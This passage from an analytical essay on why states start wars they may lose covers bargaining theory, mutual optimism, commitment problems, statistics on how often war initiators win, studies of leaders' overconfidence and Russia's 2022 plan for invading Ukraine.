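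Fearon's three main assumptions are that leaders know there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ; that they would not trade a sure half of the prize for a coin toss over all of it; and that the states can divide the prize. A throne or a holy city looks hard to divide, but Fearon answers that states can usually add money or concessions on other matters. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President William McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done for construction contracts.

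Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even when two states cannot divide a prize, there are deals that both prefer to war, because fighting harms both. They could draw lots for the prize, for example. The difficulty is getting them to honour the deal, since the state that loses the draw can still go to war.

The model also treats each state as a single actor that suffers the losses from its own wars. It leaves out rulers who risk their country in a war to stay in office. Fearon thought such rulers were important, but he wanted to know whether war could happen without them.

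### Secrets and bluffs

In this model, rational states would always settle if they knew everything about each other and could trust each other to keep a bargain. But real leaders have private information about their army, their plans, their allies and their willingness to suffer, and they often gain by lying about it.

Suppose A holds 10, and B does not know whether A is strong, with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance. A strong A will fight if offered less than 50, while a weak A will settle for 20. B could ask, but a weak A would also claim to be strong in the hope of getting 50. Fearon proved that in a simple bargaining model of this kind, statements that a state can make without giving anything up do not change the terms on offer or the risk of war.

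So B has to guess. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. If B offers 50, A accepts either way and B keeps 50. If B offers 20, a weak A accepts and B keeps 80, while a strong A fights, and war against a strong A is worth 30 to B. The low offer is worth 55 to B on average, so B makes it despite an even chance of war. B would do the same whenever it thought the chance that A was strong was below 60 per cent. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. B has not miscalculated, because it knowingly accepted a risk of war in return for better terms.

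A state's warning may not be believed, as happened in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had reason to issue the warning whether or not it meant to fight.

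A state can make itself more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its leaders' reputation at home. But such a step often has to create a real danger of war to be convincing, which neither side wanted. Fearon suggests that fighting can itself be such a signal. A small nation, such as the Finns facing the Soviet Union or the Chechens facing Russia, may fight a losing war to become known as hard to subdue.

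States also hide their strength. In 1950, after American forces had driven the North Korean army out of South Korea, Washington wanted to know whether China would fight if they continued into the North. China hinted that it might, but American planes found no sign of troop movements. Slantchev argues that a show of force would have kept the Americans out if they had believed it, but it would also have shown them where to bomb, and China had no air cover. China gave up its best chance of deterring the advance and instead moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea in secret, marching them only at night, so that it would have the best chance of defeating the Americans if they came. The Americans went north and ran into these soldiers.

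### Optimism on both sides

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the best-known account of how such uncertainty leads to war. In *The Causes of War* (1973) he wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Both sides expect to do well, so both demand more than the other will give. Fighting then corrects their expectations, and the war can end once they agree on who is stronger.

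Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it values war at 50 and wants at least that much from a deal. B believes A's chance is 30 per cent, so it will let A have at most 40, and there is no deal that both would accept. This is called mutual optimism, because their estimates of their own chances, 60 and 70 per cent, add up to 130.

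A little mutual optimism does not rule out a settlement. If A put its chance at 45 per cent, the estimates would add up to 115, but A would settle for 35 and B would still concede up to 40. The bargaining range disappears only when the excess over 100 per cent, multiplied by the value of the prize, is larger than the combined cost of fighting, which here means an excess of more than 20 points. The more destructive both sides expect a war to be, the more they can disagree about who would win and still avoid fighting.

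Mutual optimism also doesn't require both sides to think they will probably win. Fey and Ramsay make this point in a footnote to *Mutual Optimism and War*, and it matters a good deal for the popular version of Mearsheimer's argument. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 30 per cent, as in the original example, but B puts A's chance at only 5 per cent. A is optimistic only in comparison with B's estimate. A wants at least 20 and B will yield at most 15. If A now holds less than 20, it has reason to attack, even though both sides expect A to lose.

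Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 comes close to this. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia could beat Japan, and they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria through a year of proposals. They did not think Japan would dare to attack. At the meeting that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia did about its own untested army, and its spies had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, but it could not use this knowledge to get a better offer. As Fearon explains, the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and evidence good enough to convince them might have revealed Japan's plan.

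Historians accept that both sides in a dispute are often too optimistic about how a war would go, but theorists have argued about whether rational leaders could make this mistake. Blainey attributed the optimism to national moods that had little basis in fact. A rational leader should treat an opponent's readiness to fight as evidence that the war will go worse than expected, because the opponent has its own sources of information.

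Fearon looked for leaders who reasoned this way in a crisis. He knew of no clear case in which a government lowered its estimate of its chances of winning because an opponent stood firm, although governments often changed their minds about how determined the opponent was. He inferred that disagreements about strength may come less from secret information than from the difficulty of predicting a war. The observation is telling, but it rests on his own reading of diplomatic records, not on a systematic search.

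In 2007 Fey and Ramsay proved the suspicion, starting with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to compare, the higher number wins and both pay a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. A naive player would agree after rolling a four, five or six. But if Bob agrees only with at least a four, Alice cannot win with a four, so she should refuse. Bob reasons the same way and refuses with a four, so a five can't win either. Only sixes are left, and two sixes tie and cost both players the fee, so players who think it through never compare.

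Fey and Ramsay proved that private information never leads rational states to fight out of mutual optimism if either side can choose a settlement and war breaks out only when both stand firm. The result also holds for some kinds of irrationality, such as leaders ignoring bad news.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that a state cannot refuse a war the way Alice can refuse a bet. Suppose A holds 10 and would keep 10 under the settlement, but would rather fight because war is worth at least 20 to it. In Fey and Ramsay's model, B can prevent the war simply by choosing to negotiate, without offering A anything more, but a real state in A's position could still attack.

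Fey and Ramsay had also objected that leaders could always reopen talks. If a strong A turns down 20, B learns that A is strong, and would then rather offer 50 than fight. In their view, models that produce war at this point do so only because the rules do not allow B another offer. Slantchev and Tarar answered by modelling that option. If B can always stop a war by reopening talks, it never has to concede anything, and A is left permanently with less than it could expect from fighting. They also showed that if A might have any of three levels of strength, B cannot tell from one refusal which it is, and may gamble again.

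Their own explanation is the risk-return trade-off. In the earlier example, B thought A equally likely to be strong or weak. B would rather have given up 50 than gone straight to war, which was worth 45 to it on average. But it preferred to risk war by offering only 20, and war resulted from this attempt to give up less.

Slantchev and Tarar have the stronger argument about invasion, because no state can stay at peace just by declining to fight. Their further claim, that in the standard model war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic, depends partly on how they define "optimistic". They count B as optimistic whenever the low offer is worth the risk. With the numbers above, that includes a B that thinks A is probably strong, as long as it puts the chance below 60 per cent, which few people would call optimism.

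In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) accepted models in which either side can start a war, and found that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. By 2016 they called mutual optimism at best a partial explanation of war. This position is more defensible than their original one, and it allows Blainey's explanation to identify a common cause of war, but not the only one.

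What leaders are uncertain about also matters. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold however the bargaining is organised. When states are unsure only about how much harm a war would do to the opponent, some forms of bargaining can avoid war altogether. When they are unsure about who is stronger, and war would do fairly little harm, every form of bargaining in which states remain free to reject the terms carries some risk of war. Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with because one state's strength affects what both states can expect from a war.

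A secret alliance makes a state stronger than its opponent realises, so both sides can be optimistic about their chances in a war. A 2016 study by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, concluded that this mutual optimism was a significant factor in conflict.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight before the Second World War as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". If ignorance were the only cause of war, greater certainty should have made Britain less willing to fight. In the standard model, a state that knows exactly what its rival requires always prefers to concede it. For example, B keeps 80 if it gives A the minimum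 of 20, and gets only 60 from war.

Hitler may have doubted that Britain would fight over Poland, since it had backed down over Czechoslovakia. Powell accepts that this version of the informational account fits some of the events of 1939, but thinks it cannot easily explain Germany's all-out plans for the summer of 1940, by which time Britain's position was clear. The informational account also has trouble explaining long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After that long, the fighters must have had a fair idea of each other's strength.

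Fearon's other explanation for war, the commitment problem, covers such cases. It arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once its power has grown or its incentives have changed. No authority enforces settlements between states the way courts and police can enforce a contract within a country, so a settlement lasts only while both sides prefer it to the alternatives.

Suppose two sides, A and B, agree about who would win a war today and that B will soon be much stronger. B wants to avoid a war now, so it promises to keep to today's terms. But both know that once B is stronger, it will be able to get more by threatening to fight, and A will have to give way. If A expects to lose enough this way, it does better to fight now, even at poor odds, than to accept what B can credibly offer. A preventive war of this kind can happen without secrets, bluffs or mistakes. It can even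 depend on the two sides agreeing about their relative strength, because A fights only if it is confident that the change is coming.

Fearon and Slantchev both point out that a declining state need not fear a later attack to start a preventive war, though people often explain such wars by that fear. The rising state, B, will probably never have to attack, because the declining state, A, will concede once it is weak. A fights to avoid the bad peace it would then have to accept, so assurances that B is peaceful do not address A's reason for fighting.

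A concession can create the same problem if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns could have spared the islands, but they did not trust him to stop there, because he had just been extending his control over the Baltic states. They refused, and the Soviet Union attacked. Fearon thinks this lack of trust may have contributed to a war that both governments wanted to avoid. Japanese leaders had a similar worry about Manchuria in 1941.

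Powell showed that preventive wars, wars over strategic territory and wars driven by the advantage of striking first all depend on large and rapid shifts in power. Slow shifts are less dangerous because both sides can adjust the division of what they dispute as they go. States can sometimes reduce the danger by limiting the shift. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way of removing the rivals' reason to attack.

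Powell adds a reason for war that does not depend on broken promises. The basic model assumes that peace costs nothing, but a state may have to keep a large army for decades to deter its rival. If that costs more than a war would, avoiding war no longer produces the saving that creates the bargaining range, and the state may decide that trying to eliminate its rival would cost less than continuing to deter it.

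Powell himself warns that "commitment problem" can easily become a label for any war in which the two sides distrusted each other, which is nearly all wars. The idea explains a war only if an analyst can identify what was going to change, how fast, and why no smaller or slower concession would have dealt with it.

### Concession, war or peace

A state that expects to lose a war may give way or fight on. The Bolsheviks gave way in 1918, when they had just seized power in Russia and faced a civil war as well as the German army. They first asked for peace without losing any territory, and Germany resumed its advance. Lenin then persuaded his colleagues to sign the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, in which they gave up a quarter of the old empire's population and industry and almost all its coal mines. They lost less than they would have by fighting on, since peace let them concentrate on the civil war,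 which they won.

The side that expects to lose may also refuse to give way. In 416 BC Athens landed an overwhelming force on the neutral island of Melos and demanded tribute. The Melians admitted that the odds were against them, but said that war was unpredictable, that the gods favoured the just and that Sparta would help them. They offered friendship and neutrality, which Athens rejected as too little. No help came, and the Athenians took the city, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

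Mearsheimer's claim is about states that start wars, and Melos did not start that one. But in the bargaining model, a state that expects to lose may either be attacked or attack, depending on how much it already holds. A has a 30 per cent chance of victory, so when it holds 60 it has too much for its strength and must give something up or risk being attacked. With the same chance of victory but only 10, it may attack if the other side will not give it more.

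This also complicates Mearsheimer's more careful claim, that poor military prospects make a state less likely to attack. The claim is right if everything else stays the same, but the state's opponent can also see those prospects getting worse and will ask for more. Suppose A holds 30 and its chance of winning falls from 30 to 10 per cent. A will now accept almost any terms rather than fight, but B will no longer let it keep more than 20. The bargaining range has moved down but is no narrower. A has become less likely to attack, but peace is no safer, because B, which was content before, now has a reason to threaten war.

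Mearsheimer could fairly answer that he set out to explain when a potential attacker holds back, not how often wars occur. His claim still depends on the offers available, so someone predicting whether a weak state will attack needs to know what it already has, what its opponent will concede and whether it can trust the opponent to keep to those terms. This is hard to test against the historical record, because cases in which a weak state threatened war and got what it wanted do not appear in counts of wars.

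## How often the states that start wars win them

Bargaining theory explains why a state might attack despite poor odds, but not how often states do so. To find out, political scientists have used lists of past wars that record who started each one and who won. If states attacked only when they expected to win, and judged their chances well, they would win most of the wars they started. Initiators won nearly three-quarters of their wars in the nineteenth century, but only about a third between 1945 and 1991. These figures depend heavily on definitions, and the lists do not record what leaders expected.

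### The main counts

An early count, in Bueno de Mesquita's *The War Trap*, found that the initiator won 42 of the 58 wars between states from 1815 to 1974, or 72 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita took this as evidence that leaders start wars deliberately. If wars broke out by accident, he argued, there should be no link between starting a war and winning it.

Wang and Ray (1994), in *Beginners and Winners*, looked further back, at just over 100 wars since 1495 that involved a great power. The states that started these wars won 56, 52 and 53 per cent of them in the first three centuries, 74 per cent in the nineteenth century and 67 per cent in the twentieth. Wang and Ray thought this variation gave some support both to scholars who see war as calculated and to those who see it as a product of mistakes.

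Lindley and Schildkraut (2005), in *Is War Rational?*, combined existing datasets to study 79 wars between 1815 and 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They used two separate records of who won and averaged the results. Initiators won 55 per cent of the wars overall, but did much worse over time:

| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
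| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Two newer studies include wars since 1991. *Political Regimes and Institutional Design as Factors in War* (Lytvyn and Demchenko, 2026) covers 59 wars from 1919 to 2020. It includes much smaller wars, requiring only that each main participant lost at least 50 soldiers or sent at least 600. Of the 153 participants, 61 won, 55 lost and 37 drew. The correlation between starting a war and its outcome was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship, so participants that started wars did about as well as the others.

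In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) examined 88 uses of force between states since 1945, including what governments call interventions, and found low rates of both military and political success. In an earlier book, on wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers, he found that the states that started them won only about half militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter.

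### Who started the war?

Most of these studies use the Correlates of War, an academic dataset in which the initiator is the first side to attack in strength. A related dataset, Militarized Interstate Disputes, also covers threats and minor clashes. It records which state took the first military action, however small, and separately records which state wanted to change the status quo.

The *Technical Appendix for "Is War Rational?"* lists 22 of the 79 wars in which the two datasets name different initiators. Under the rule about first military actions, Poland counts as the initiator of the Second World War in Europe, and Ethiopia counts as the initiator of its 1935 war with Italy.

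Lindley and Schildkraut avoided these results by treating the state that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator. When both sides wanted change, or neither did, they chose the one that first attacked in strength. But their rule also produces odd results. It makes Russia the initiator of the 1904 war, although Japan attacked first, and Turkey the initiator of the 1911 war, in which Italy invaded Ottoman Libya. Japan and Italy won, so the rule counts both wars as defeats for the initiator. It has the opposite effect on the Vietnam War, which becomes a victory for the initiator because the rule names North Vietnam instead of the United States.

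Mearsheimer's claim is about the decision to attack, so it is better tested by defining the initiator as the state that first attacked in strength. By that definition, and using the Correlates of War record of who won, initiators won 62 per cent of the wars overall, 75 per cent of those up to 1900 and 53 per cent of those after. In Lindley and Schildkraut's war-by-war table, initiators defined this way won nine of the 23 wars since 1945, lost eight and drew six. Their success rate still declines over time, but by less than under the other definition.

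Lindley and Schildkraut also tried the other combinations of definitions. The overall win rate ranged from 46 to 62 per cent, below Bueno de Mesquita's 72 per cent, and every combination showed a fall after 1900. Even when they stopped at 1974, as he did, their method gave 58.5 per cent. They suggest that the difference came from his recoding of some wars, later revisions to the Correlates of War data, or their definition of the initiator.

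The underlying data also contain errors. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Reiter, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) checked the 95 wars in a later version of the Correlates of War list against the project's own rules. It concluded that more than 30 per cent needed correcting, either in the initiator, outcome or participants recorded or because the war's place on the list was wrong. *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001* (Gibler, Miller and Little) reported a five-year check of the other dataset and recommended dropping 251 disputes, over 10 per cent of the total. With only 23 wars since 1945, correcting two or three could change the win rate by around ten percentage points.

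### What counts as winning?

The two datasets also disagree about outcomes. For the same initiators, Lindley and Schildkraut found 48 victories in the Correlates of War data and 39 in the disputes data. The Correlates of War data list Pakistan as the winner of its 1965 war with India, while the disputes data list that war as a stalemate. The Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88 is a draw in one dataset and a defeat for Iraq, the initiator, in the other. Egypt's 1973 war is a defeat in one and a stalemate in the other, and neither label reflects what Sadat gained politically.

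Draws matter most for the period since 1945. In wars that had a clear winner, initiators were about as likely to win as to lose. They won eight and lost nine in the Correlates of War data, and won seven and lost nine in the disputes data. The figure of 33 per cent is lower because it is the share of all wars that initiators won, including draws. Lindley and Schildkraut at one point write of a 67 per cent "loss rate", but this counts draws as losses.

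Whether a draw is a failure depends on what the initiator wanted. A state that planned to conquer its neighbour has failed if the war ends where it began, but one that wanted only to seize a strip of land might be satisfied with a ceasefire. The *Inter StateWars Codebook* (2023), which explains the Correlates of War categories, has separate labels for a compromise, a stalemate, a conflict that continues below the level of war and a war that turns into another type of war. An invasion that topples a government and then meets an insurgency could fit the last label, and a researcher has to decide whether to call it a victory.

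Another problem is that a large war can involve several decisions to attack. Lindley and Schildkraut's data count the Second World War in Europe as a single war that Germany started and lost, but Germany attacked several countries in separate decisions and defeated Poland in 1939 and France in 1940. Someone testing whether leaders attack when they expect to win would want to count those decisions separately. The dataset that accompanies *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* makes this easier by dividing the world wars and other large wars into smaller ones, each with its own initiator and outcome.

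### Strength, allies and long wars

Even states much stronger than their targets often fail to win the wars they start. Lindley and Schildkraut measured strength with an index that combines military spending, troop numbers, energy use, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. In 38 of the 79 wars, the initiator was at least three times as strong as its target on this index. Initiators won about 62 per cent of these 38 wars, and 42 per cent of those since 1945.

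Of the 79 initiators, 30 were weaker than their targets, and they won about half their wars. Strength may still matter a lot, because weak states that choose to attack are not typical weak states. Many probably had some advantage that the index doesn't measure, such as surprise, a good plan or an enemy with most of its army elsewhere. That would fit Mearsheimer's view that how an army plans to fight matters more than its size. A forecaster who compares only the two countries' resources will therefore often be wrong about who is likely to attack.

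Many of the stronger initiators failed because other countries joined in. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 72 per cent of the wars that nobody else joined after the first day, but 25 per cent of the eight that others did join. Initiators, whatever their strength, won 22 per cent of the nine wars in which another country came to the target's aid. Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in August 1990, as its leaders may have expected, but then lost the war to a coalition that included the United States and eleven other countries.

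Initiators also do worse in long wars. Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, found support for this in a statistical study of 104 wars between 1816 and 1991. In Lindley and Schildkraut's data, the wars that initiators lost lasted 27 to 61 per cent longer than those they won, depending on which record of outcomes is used, and initiators suffered three to four times as many casualties in them. These results suggest that attackers are right to want a quick victory, as Mearsheimer says they do. But the results are weak evidence that attackers plan for one, because a quick, successful attack makes a war short whatever the attacker expected.

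### Do democracies choose their wars better?

In *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, Reiter and Stam (1998) analysed all wars between states from 1816 to 1982, using a statistical model that allowed for differences in strength, strategy and terrain. Democracies that started wars were significantly more likely to win than other states that did so. Democracies that were attacked also did better than other targets, but the relationship was weaker.

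There are two main explanations for why democracies win more often. They may fight better, in which case they should do well whether they attack or defend. Or their leaders may choose wars more carefully, because they expect to lose office after a defeat and because public debate exposes bad plans. In that case, only democracies that start wars should do unusually well. Reiter and Stam's results suggest that both explanations may be partly right.

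The second explanation supports Mearsheimer's more careful claim. If democratic leaders win more often because they turn down unpromising wars, then poor prospects deter them from attacking. But this selectivity is hard to separate from fighting ability. Reed and Clark (2000), in *War Initiators and War Winners*, examined the problem using simulated data, where they knew the true causes of victory. They found that if democracies choose their wars differently from other states, a study that ignores this may greatly overestimate democracies' fighting ability.

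Lytvyn and Demchenko found a similar pattern in their newer data. Democracies won 27 wars, lost six and drew seven, while autocracies won 20, lost 25 and drew 17. These figures include every participant, not only the states that started the wars. The study also does not adjust for wealth, military strength or alliances, so many of the democracies may have won because they were rich or had powerful allies.

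### The wars that never happened

The win rate alone cannot show whether poor prospects of winning deter states from attacking, because lists of wars leave out the attacks that leaders considered and rejected.

Suppose leaders consider an attack on 200 occasions. On some they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, which is a good prospect, and on the others they have a 30 per cent chance, which is a poor one. They attack 20 times, ten times with each kind of prospect, and win ten of the wars. Whether the poor prospects deterred them depends on how often each kind came up:

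| | Occasions with good prospects | Occasions with poor prospects | Wars won | Did prospects matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 100, of which 10 led to war | 100, of which 10 led to war | 10 of 20 | No |
| Second case | 20, of which 10 led to war | 180, of which 10 led to war | 10 of 20 | Yes, greatly |

In the second case, leaders were nine times as likely to attack when their prospects were good. But both cases produce the same list of 20 wars, of which the initiator won ten.

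The lists also leave out gains that states made by threatening war, as Germany did when it took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938. Weak targets often give in to such threats, so strong states fight mainly the ones that refuse. Some refuse because they have allies or other advantages that the strength index does not measure. The 62 per cent win rate for much stronger initiators therefore probably understates how much strength helps.

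Selection could also explain part of the decline in initiators' success. Lindley and Schildkraut blame worse judgement. They note that states have started wars at a roughly constant rate since 1920, even though the odds of winning have fallen, and conclude that leaders have not learned. But the number of states grew greatly in that time, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 166 in 1991, so a constant number of wars means that each state started fewer on average. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used a different dataset, of conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that such wars began far less often after 1950.

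If most states have given up wars of conquest, including ones they would probably have won, states with an urgent reason to fight may start a larger share of the wars that remain. Initiators would then win less often even if leaders judged their chances as well as they did in the nineteenth century. The win rate alone doesn't show how much of the decline this explains.

### From outcomes to expectations

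Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, so they treat victory as a sign that a state calculated well and defeat as a sign that it miscalculated. They would take a win rate of two-thirds to mean that leaders mostly calculate well, and a rate of one-third to mean that leaders mostly miscalculate.

But a state that calculates well can still lose wars. Suppose it attacks only when it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and its estimates are always right. It will lose four wars in ten on average. If it starts five wars, it has about a one in three chance of losing at least three of them. With the values used earlier for victory, defeat and the losses from fighting, each war is worth 50 to the state on average, so if peace is worth 40, it was right to start all five.

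Lindley and Schildkraut answer that luck should not favour either side, and that bad luck cannot explain a steady decline. They are right about the decline, but how much luck could explain since 1945 depends on how draws are treated. If each of the 23 initiators had a 60 per cent chance of outright victory, they would win eight or fewer wars only about 1 per cent of the time. Excluding the draws leaves 17 wars, and with the same 60 per cent chance in each, initiators would win eight or fewer about 20 per cent of the time. Both calculations treat the wars as independent of each other, which is only roughly true.

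Luck is not the only difficulty, because very different expectations can produce the same win rate. Each of the following would give the 55 per cent that Lindley and Schildkraut found:

| What initiators expected | Their real chances | Wars started by states that expected to lose |
|---|---|---|
| All expected a 55% chance | 55% | None |
| Half expected 80%, half expected 30% | As they expected | Half |
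| All expected an 80% chance | 55% | None |

In the first row, leaders take reasonable gambles. In the second, they also judge their chances correctly, but half attack knowing they will probably lose. In the third, no leader expects to lose, but all are overconfident.

Lindley and Schildkraut consider the second possibility, using Sadat as an example, and reply that he would have preferred to regain the Sinai by winning the war. But nearly every leader prefers victory to defeat, and that preference does not show that they expect to win. Lindley and Schildkraut accept that the low win rate could reflect either more mistakes or a greater willingness to fight losing wars, and that only further evidence can show which explanation is right.

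A later paper by one of them, Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006), gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Lindley identified 15 wars in which a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. He assumed that contented states attack mainly because they fear an enemy attack or a shift in power. On average, these initiators had 45 per cent of the two sides' combined strength, compared with 70 per cent for the initiators in the 53 wars where a dissatisfied state attacked a contented one. The contented initiators won 47 per cent of their wars, while the dissatisfied ones won 57 to 66 per cent.

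This fits the idea that states accept worse odds when peace looks dangerous. But 15 wars is a small sample, and Lindley inferred the motives from the datasets' labels without examining what leaders said. One of the 15 is the Vietnam War, with the United States as the fearful initiator, and he admits that many analysts would hesitate to call that war pre-emptive or preventive.

The counts show that states that started wars usually won them in the nineteenth century but have not since 1945. They don't show whether poor prospects make an attack less likely, because they omit the attacks that never took place. They also don't show how often states start wars they expect to lose, because a defeat does not reveal what the loser expected. But the record since 1945 makes it hard to believe that initiators generally had good odds and knew it. Either many leaders overrated their chances or many attacked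 knowing that the odds were poor, and only evidence of what they believed beforehand can show which was more common.

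## How well leaders judge their chances before a war

A lost war does not show whether its planners misjudged the odds or were just unlucky. Researchers have therefore tested the judgement of large groups of officials and volunteers, and examined the plans for particular wars to see what the planners expected. Both kinds of evidence suggest that people who plan wars are often far too confident.

### Tests of judgement

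A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 90 per cent likely happen nine times in ten. If those events happen only six times in ten, the forecaster is overconfident.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) measured the calibration of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. He surveyed them at four colleges for senior staff, including the US National War College. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

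Statements that the officials called 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. When they put the chance at 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. Answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and about two-thirds scored worse than 0.25.

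If leaders' forecasts of war are this far off, the errors could lead a state to attack when it would be better off at peace. In the earlier example, a state that values peace at 75 should attack only if its chance of winning is above 85 per cent. If its advisers put the chance at 90 per cent, its leaders will value war at 80 and attack. But if such forecasts come true only 57 per cent of the time, war is worth 47, which is less than peace.

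Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Friedman takes this as a sign that the bias is easy to reduce. It is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the trained group still did worse than people who answered 50 per cent throughout.

The officials answered quickly and had little at stake, so Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition. More careful judgments may be better calibrated. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts on the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the forecasts underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later analysis,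 and that leaders often decide in a hurry or without reading the analysis.

Overconfidence in this sense also differs from optimism. An official who is too sure of defeat is as badly calibrated as one who is too sure of victory, and might talk a government out of a war it would have won. Friedman did find a bias towards believing whatever the question proposed. He wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave them to different officials. Half might estimate the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110. A leader who asks whether an invasion will succeed may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one who asks whether it will fail.

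*Overconfidence in Wargames*, a 2006 paper by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, reports an experiment in which about 200 volunteers played in pairs, each leading an imaginary country in a dispute over diamonds on the border. Before the game, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. On average they expected to finish well above the middle, so as a group they were overconfident. Players with higher expectations were more likely to attack and tended to finish lower. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Men also had more testosterone, but it did not predict confidence within either sex, so the researchers could not separate its effect from other differences between men and women.

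The experiment links confidence to attacking, which Friedman's survey does not. But the experiment doesn't prove that confidence caused the attacks, since a competitive person may be both confident and aggressive. The players also decided alone, while governments have staff who are supposed to catch mistakes.

### Russia's plan for Ukraine, 2022

Russia had those staffs when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and its leaders still badly misjudged the war. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, gives the fullest account of their plan. It draws on captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's general staff. Zabrodskyi and his colleagues call it testimony, not scholarship, because they cannot publish much of their evidence. Two of the four took part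 in Ukraine's wartime decisions, so the report is partisan, but orders to Russian units are good evidence of what Russian planners expected.

The planners expected to defeat Ukraine in ten days and to be ready to annex it by August. Missiles and aircraft would destroy Ukraine's air defences and headquarters, and special services would kill or capture its leaders. Some ground forces would surround Kyiv while others trapped about half the Ukrainian army in the eastern region of Donbas. A Russian-controlled group in the Ukrainian parliament would then form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance. Regions that resisted would lose electricity, water and money from the central bank.

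Many details of the plan make sense only if Russia expected a quick victory. The opening strikes were to spare power stations and railways, because Russia would need them for the occupation. Units had orders to drive in columns along the roads and go around any resistance. The planners assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops. A captured timetable scheduled one Russian tank army to spend the tenth day clearing up "individual scattered units" of the Ukrainian forces. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti accidentally published material prepared for a victory. *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), from the Oxford research centre CCW, infers from this material that Russia had hoped to secure Kyiv in two days and present the West with an accomplished fact.

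Part of the plan worked. Russia misled Ukraine about where the main attack would come, and had twelve times as many troops as the defenders north of Kyiv. But the Russian units there received their orders only hours before crossing the border and were not ready to carry them out. Massed fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades stopped the advance while Ukraine mobilised. After about five weeks Russia gave up on Kyiv and turned to Donbas, where it did better because Ukraine was running out of ammunition. By June Russian artillery was firing ten times as much as Ukraine's. Ukraine took the initiative only when its long-range weapons threatened Russian supply lines, and by then it depended on Western governments for equipment. Three years after the invasion the two armies were still fighting a war of attrition.

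This evidence counts against Mearsheimer's view that Russia made a limited-aims attack. He points to the small size of the invasion force, but a small force would also make sense if Russia expected little resistance, and the orders went well beyond seizing a strip of territory. The evidence fits his general theory fairly well, because Russia attacked with a plan that it expected to bring a quick victory. In a book extract in UnHerd (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato note that American intelligence had also told the White House that Russia would win within days, but they still deny that Putin meant to conquer all of Ukraine.

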